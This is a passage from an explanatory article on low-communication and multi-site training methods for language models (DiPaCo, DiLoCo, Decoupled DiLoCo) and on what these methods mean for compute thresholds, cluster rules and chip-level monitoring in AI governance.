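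The joined model matched the perplexity of 15.0 that the same model reached with ordinary training, after longer separate training and 30,000 further steps as a whole. It used 285.0×10¹⁸ FLOPs, 6% more than the ordinary run's 268.4×10¹⁸. Sabry and colleagues calculated that the method would save computation if at least three training runs reused the frozen model. They estimated that training could also take less time, but did not measure it. The final 30,000 steps still need an island large enough for the complete model because they train all the layers together.

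Separate training may save more when developers want to change an existing model, which was part of DiPaCo's long-term purpose. In *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026), Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues added separately trained experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety to a finished model with 7 billion parameters. The result averaged 49.1 points across seven categories of tests, against 50.5 for a model made by repeating the later stages of training with all the new data. Developers would have to repeat those stages for every change, whereas with separate experts they need to retrain only one expert and the router. Mathematics scores fell only from 57.9 to 56.2 as the team added the other three experts.

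Some recent work uses the idea of paths without reducing communication. In an ordinary mixture of experts, a token's path is the sequence of experts it passes through. With 16 experts in each of 24 layers, about 10²⁹ paths are possible, but Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) found in *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* that most tokens follow a tiny fraction of them. The researchers strengthened this tendency by making each group of four consecutive layers share a router. Perplexity fell from 12.91 to 12.29 with the same amount of training computation, and a 16-billion-parameter version beat its ordinary counterpart on 10 of 12 tasks.

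Gu and colleagues also restricted a model to the 500 paths most common early in training, and it performed about as well as one without the restriction. With only 10 paths, it did clearly worse. A few hundred paths can therefore be enough for a good model, although these paths process single tokens and DiPaCo's process whole documents. *EMO* is closer to DiPaCo because it selects a pool of experts for each document. At its strictest setting, all tokens in a document use the same experts. But Gu's method and *EMO* both train all their experts together, so the chips still need fast connections.

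## Later training runs across sites and the limits of compute oversight

In April 2024, a few weeks after DiPaCo appeared, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 367* that much AI policy assumes a model is trained in one big data centre, and that governments can control such data centres because there are few of them. He argued that DiPaCo pointed to a problem for governments, because effective training across many small sites would undermine that assumption. He expected Google to develop such training anyway, because much larger models would need more hardware than any existing data centre could hold.

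Clark noted that DiPaCo had worked only at small scale. His argument was about where the research was heading, and its strength depends on what the rules measure and how well training across sites works with larger models.

### Total computation and large sites

Compute oversight uses rules and monitoring to govern AI development through the chips and computation involved. Some rules are based on the total number of operations used to train a model, wherever the chips are. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. As Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A US executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.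 President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The same order also had a rule for chip clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second and had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes roughly 100,000 NVIDIA H100 processors.

DiPaCo increases the total computation used to train a model but needs less computing hardware at each site. It used an estimated 21 times as much training computation as the dense model it was compared with, so a DiPaCo model would cross a FLOP threshold sooner than a dense model of similar quality. If the same ratio held for large models, a DiPaCo model would need 2.1×10²⁵ FLOPs to match a dense model trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs, which would put it over the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs.

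Training split across islands would fall outside a rule about clusters much more easily. An island in the DiPaCo experiments had at most 16 A100 processors, which can perform about 5×10¹⁵ operations per second, a twenty-thousandth of the US limit. But the prototype didn't really test that rule, because all 256 islands running at once would still have had only about an eightieth of the capacity it covered.

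Clark's argument therefore applies more directly to rules about sites than to rules about total compute. But rules about total compute depend on someone reporting it to regulators. Ansari points out that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical means of checking them. Outsiders can roughly estimate how much training a single large site could do from its size and power use. This would be harder for a run spread over many sites that also do other work.

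The long-term plan behind DiPaCo would make even a model's total training compute hard to define. If many groups kept adding modules to a shared model for years, as Douillard and colleagues hoped, a regulator would have to decide whose computation to count and who should report it.

### From Streaming DiLoCo to Decoupled DiLoCo

The main evidence on larger models comes from successors to DiLoCo. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) divides the parameters into fragments and exchanges them at different times, which lowers the peak load on the network. Workers continue training while a fragment is in transit, and they compress the numbers they send to four bits each. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the research organisation Epoch AI put the combined bandwidth saving at about 100-fold compared with data parallelism.

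Adding workers still makes training less efficient. Using scaling laws for DiLoCo that Charles and colleagues published in 2025, Epoch AI calculated that going from one worker to eight lowers model quality as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. A simple extrapolation to 10,000 workers gives a factor of about six.

Streaming DiLoCo also keeps all workers synchronized, so one slow or broken island can hold up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, which Google published in April 2026, removes this dependence. Each island, called a learner, trains a complete copy of the model at its own speed. The team divided the parameters into 24 fragments. After each training step, a central program called the syncer collects one fragment from the learners, so it collects each fragment once every 24 steps. The syncer carries out DiLoCo's outer step for that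 fragment and sends the result back. The learners keep training in the meantime and replace their own version of the fragment when the new one arrives, about two steps later.

The syncer does not need every learner to respond. In most of the experiments it required only one, and then used any spare time to wait for others. Learners that have done more work since their last update count for more. If a learner has processed n tokens in s steps, its weight is

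$$w = n \times \frac{n}{s}$$

A learner that has lost half its chips and processes half as much text in the same number of steps gets a quarter of the usual weight. After a short interruption, a learner continues from its old parameters and catches up as new fragments arrive, but after a long one it copies the current state from a healthy learner.

As in DiPaCo, averaging makes the outer gradient too small when many learners take part. Instead of DiPaCo's square-root correction, Decoupled DiLoCo averages the lengths and the directions of the learners' changes separately. For changes v₁ to v_M from M learners, it computes

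$$\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lVert v_i\rVert\right)\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert}, \qquad u=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

The result keeps the typical length of a single learner's change, regardless of how many learners take part. With 16 learners, using this rule for everything except the embedding matrix raised the average score from 52.7 to 54.5 on text tests and from 28.2 to 33.6 on image tests. The rule made less difference with eight learners.

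### Failures, speed and quality

Decoupled DiLoCo's main purpose is to keep training going when chips fail. The team simulated clusters in which each chip fails once a year on average. With 1.2 million chips, that means a failure about every 26 seconds. Ordinary data parallelism stops whenever a chip fails, while an elastic version pauses and then continues without the affected group of chips. With Decoupled DiLoCo, only the learner with the failed chip has to pause.

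| Share of time spent on useful training (simulated) | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Elastic data parallelism | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |

The experiments used thousands of chips at most, and the team reproduced the effect of larger failures by shrinking the batches. Decoupled DiLoCo hardly reduced model quality. Douillard reported an average benchmark score of 64.1% for versions of Google's Gemma 4 models trained with it, compared with 64.4% for data parallelism. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens with failures as frequent as in a cluster of 1.2 million chips, scored 69.8 on text and 58.6 on images, compared with 69.7 and 59.4 for elastic data parallelism.

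In a separate test, the team trained a model with 12 billion parameters using eight learners in four regions of the United States: one in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two on the Great Plains. Links between regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training ran at about the same speed as with all the learners in one data centre, while data parallelism over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The team called this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large run across regions would reserve more bandwidth. They published only the speed of this run, and the benchmark scores come from other models.

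Their simulations give a better idea of how much bandwidth a planned run would need. For a 5-billion-parameter model spread over eight data centres, with one-second steps, data parallelism needed 198 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo needed 3.3 gigabits per second, or 0.84 if it compressed the outer gradients to four bits. That compression raised the loss by only 0.09%, but compressing to two bits raised it by 32%.

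Decoupled DiLoCo can also use chips that are free for only part of a run. In one experiment, the number of learners rose from four to 16 for half of the total computation. Training took 62% of its usual time, compared with 80% for data parallelism under the same conditions, and test scores stayed about the same. Unlike DiPaCo, Decoupled DiLoCo saved this time without increasing the total computation.

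Decoupled DiLoCo extends DiLoCo and does not use DiPaCo's paths. Every learner in these runs holds the whole model, so the smallest island still limits the model's size. Decoupled DiLoCo's success at 12 billion parameters is evidence that occasional exchanges work between distant sites, but the runs did not test whether paths with shared modules would work at that size.

Developers of decentralised training have also tried to get around the memory limit by placing a model's layers on different machines, as the startup Pluralis Research did with an 8-billion-parameter model described by Epoch AI. The machines must exchange intermediate results as text passes through the layers. This traffic grows in proportion to the width of the layers, while computation grows with the square of the width, so large models lose a smaller share of their time to communication. Pluralis also compressed the intermediate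 results by up to a factor of 100. DiPaCo avoids this traffic because each island holds a complete path.

### Large runs that already span several sites

Leading companies have begun to train models across sites without relying on DiPaCo. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) names OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, though the distances between the data centres are not public. It expects limited power supply to lead to more multi-site training. The largest training runs already needed well over 100 megawatts in 2025, and projections for 2030 reached 5 gigawatts or more, which is hard to obtain in one place.

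NVIDIA tested training a 340-billion-parameter model, Nemotron-4, on 3,072 graphics processors split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometres apart. Training was over 96% as efficient as at a single site. Shilov reported in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* that by November 2026, Google, Cisco and Marvell were working on networks to connect very large clusters in different regions.

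These examples weaken the assumption that one model comes from one data centre, but they do not show a move toward small islands like DiPaCo's. Epoch AI suggests that a company that cannot get 10 gigawatts in one place might use ten one-gigawatt sites. Each site would still be enormous, so a rule about large clusters could cover it. Smaller islands would be harder to notice, but a company that can build large sites with fast links has little reason to use them if it wants to train efficiently.

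### Do compute thresholds still make sense?

The policy analyst Dean Ball was sceptical of compute thresholds before training across sites became a concern. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, he argued that any fixed threshold becomes outdated. As computation gets cheaper, a rule meant for a few large companies gradually covers small ones too. Clark had estimated in 2024 that 10²⁵ FLOPs cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million, and more developers can afford that much computation as prices fall. But if lawmakers raise the threshold, they miss smaller models that have become as capable as earlier large ones. Ball noted that models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks 18 months after its release. OpenAI's then-new o1 models also gained ability by computing for longer when answering a question, which a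 threshold for training computation does not measure.

Training across several data centres added to Ball's doubts. He calls this decentralised training, although one organisation may run all the sites. Proposed rules would have required data centres to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a very large model. If such a rule applies to each provider separately, it may not cover a run that uses several. Ball was not worried about the leading companies, and he thought training was unlikely ever to spread to millions of home computers.

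He also said nobody yet knew whether a run could combine data centres belonging to different companies, how many sites it could use, how far apart they could be, or whether it could mix different kinds of chip. Decoupled DiLoCo has since provided part of the answer. It worked across four distant regions, and on a mix of two generations of Google's chips it trained about as well as a synchronised setup that waited for the slower chips. Google owned all the hardware, so it remains unknown whether this method can combine data centres belonging to different companies.

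Ball thought thresholds were adequate for identifying the models that the largest companies would train over the next couple of years. For the longer term, he wanted governments to build institutions that could cope with AI they did not control. His objection is broader than Clark's, since most of it would still apply even if all training stayed in single data centres.

Kryś and colleagues see more room for policy. They distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several sites, from decentralised training, in which a community contributes chips without central control. A regulator can still question a company that trains across its own data centres, and the company can stop the run. In a fully decentralised network, there might be nobody able to stop it. No training system was fully decentralised by mid-2025, though some startups aimed for this. DiPaCo would not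 qualify either, because it relies on central services.

They also warn that methods with little communication could help a developer hide the full size of a run, and that efforts to identify customers and monitor workloads were progressing too slowly. They could not say how likely anyone is to attempt such concealment.

Kryś and colleagues argue that export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to certain countries, remain useful despite such methods. Training with less communication changes how developers can use chips but does not reduce the number they need. Large companies can adopt any useful technique themselves and still have more chips than their rivals. The most advanced chips also have very fast memory, which can account for nearly half their cost, and better training across sites does not replace it.

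DiPaCo is an extreme case that supports this argument. It used 32 times as many chips as its dense counterpart, so a country short of chips would gain little from copying it. Controls on fast connections between sites are less effective, since DiLoCo and its successors reduce the need for such connections. Kryś and colleagues suggest that regulators could look at memory speed and at the connections between chips inside a single machine, where training still depends on rapid data exchange.

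### Training by many independent contributors

Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that it was technically feasible for volunteers or small data centres to train a leading model over the internet, but that they were unlikely to gather enough computing power this decade. INTELLECT-1, one of the largest training runs conducted over the internet, had used about 6×10²² FLOPs to train a model of 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Its contributors trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent seven minutes exchanging results. Epoch AI thought stronger compression and better overlap between training and communication could allow much larger runs, though developers had not yet tested many of these techniques together or at scale.

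The largest decentralised training runs used about a thousandth of the computation of the largest ordinary ones. Their computation was growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both rates continued. Epoch AI doubted that these growth rates would last, and looked at two earlier projects to see how large a network of independent contributors might become.

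One was Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers for research on proteins. At its peak it performed 2.43×10¹⁸ operations per second. Over 100 days, that comes to

$$2.43\times10^{18} \times 100 \times 86{,}400 \approx 2.1\times10^{25}$$

operations. This is twice the EU threshold but only a fifth of the former US one. Kryś and colleagues caution against reading such figures as training capacity, because protein simulation and AI training use chips very differently. The other project was Bitcoin, whose network contains about $30 billion worth of equipment. The same money could build a data centre of about one gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3×10²⁷ FLOPs. That comparison shows how much money a network can attract, but Bitcoin pays its contributors, and a training project would have to find some comparable reward.

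A lot of computing power is also outside the biggest sites. Epoch AI estimated that the world had AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, while the largest data centres held about 300,000, less than 2% of the total. Some of the rest must be idle at times, but a project could use only a fraction of it.

Decentralised projects may limit what regulation can achieve even if they remain behind the leading companies. Their models could grow large enough to matter, and Epoch AI notes that rules enforced through large data centres would not reach them. A compute threshold low enough to include these models might also cover many harmless projects.

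Closer monitoring of chips could fill part of this gap, but it would reduce privacy. Ansari thinks cloud companies' existing records of chip use and billing are good enough for basic monitoring, but each company has records only for its own customers. Classifiers that recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic have reached 95% accuracy when operators cooperate, but they do worse when a run uses several providers. A meter inside each chip could count operations wherever the chip is. No working prototype exists, and Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop one and another four years to install it in enough data centres.
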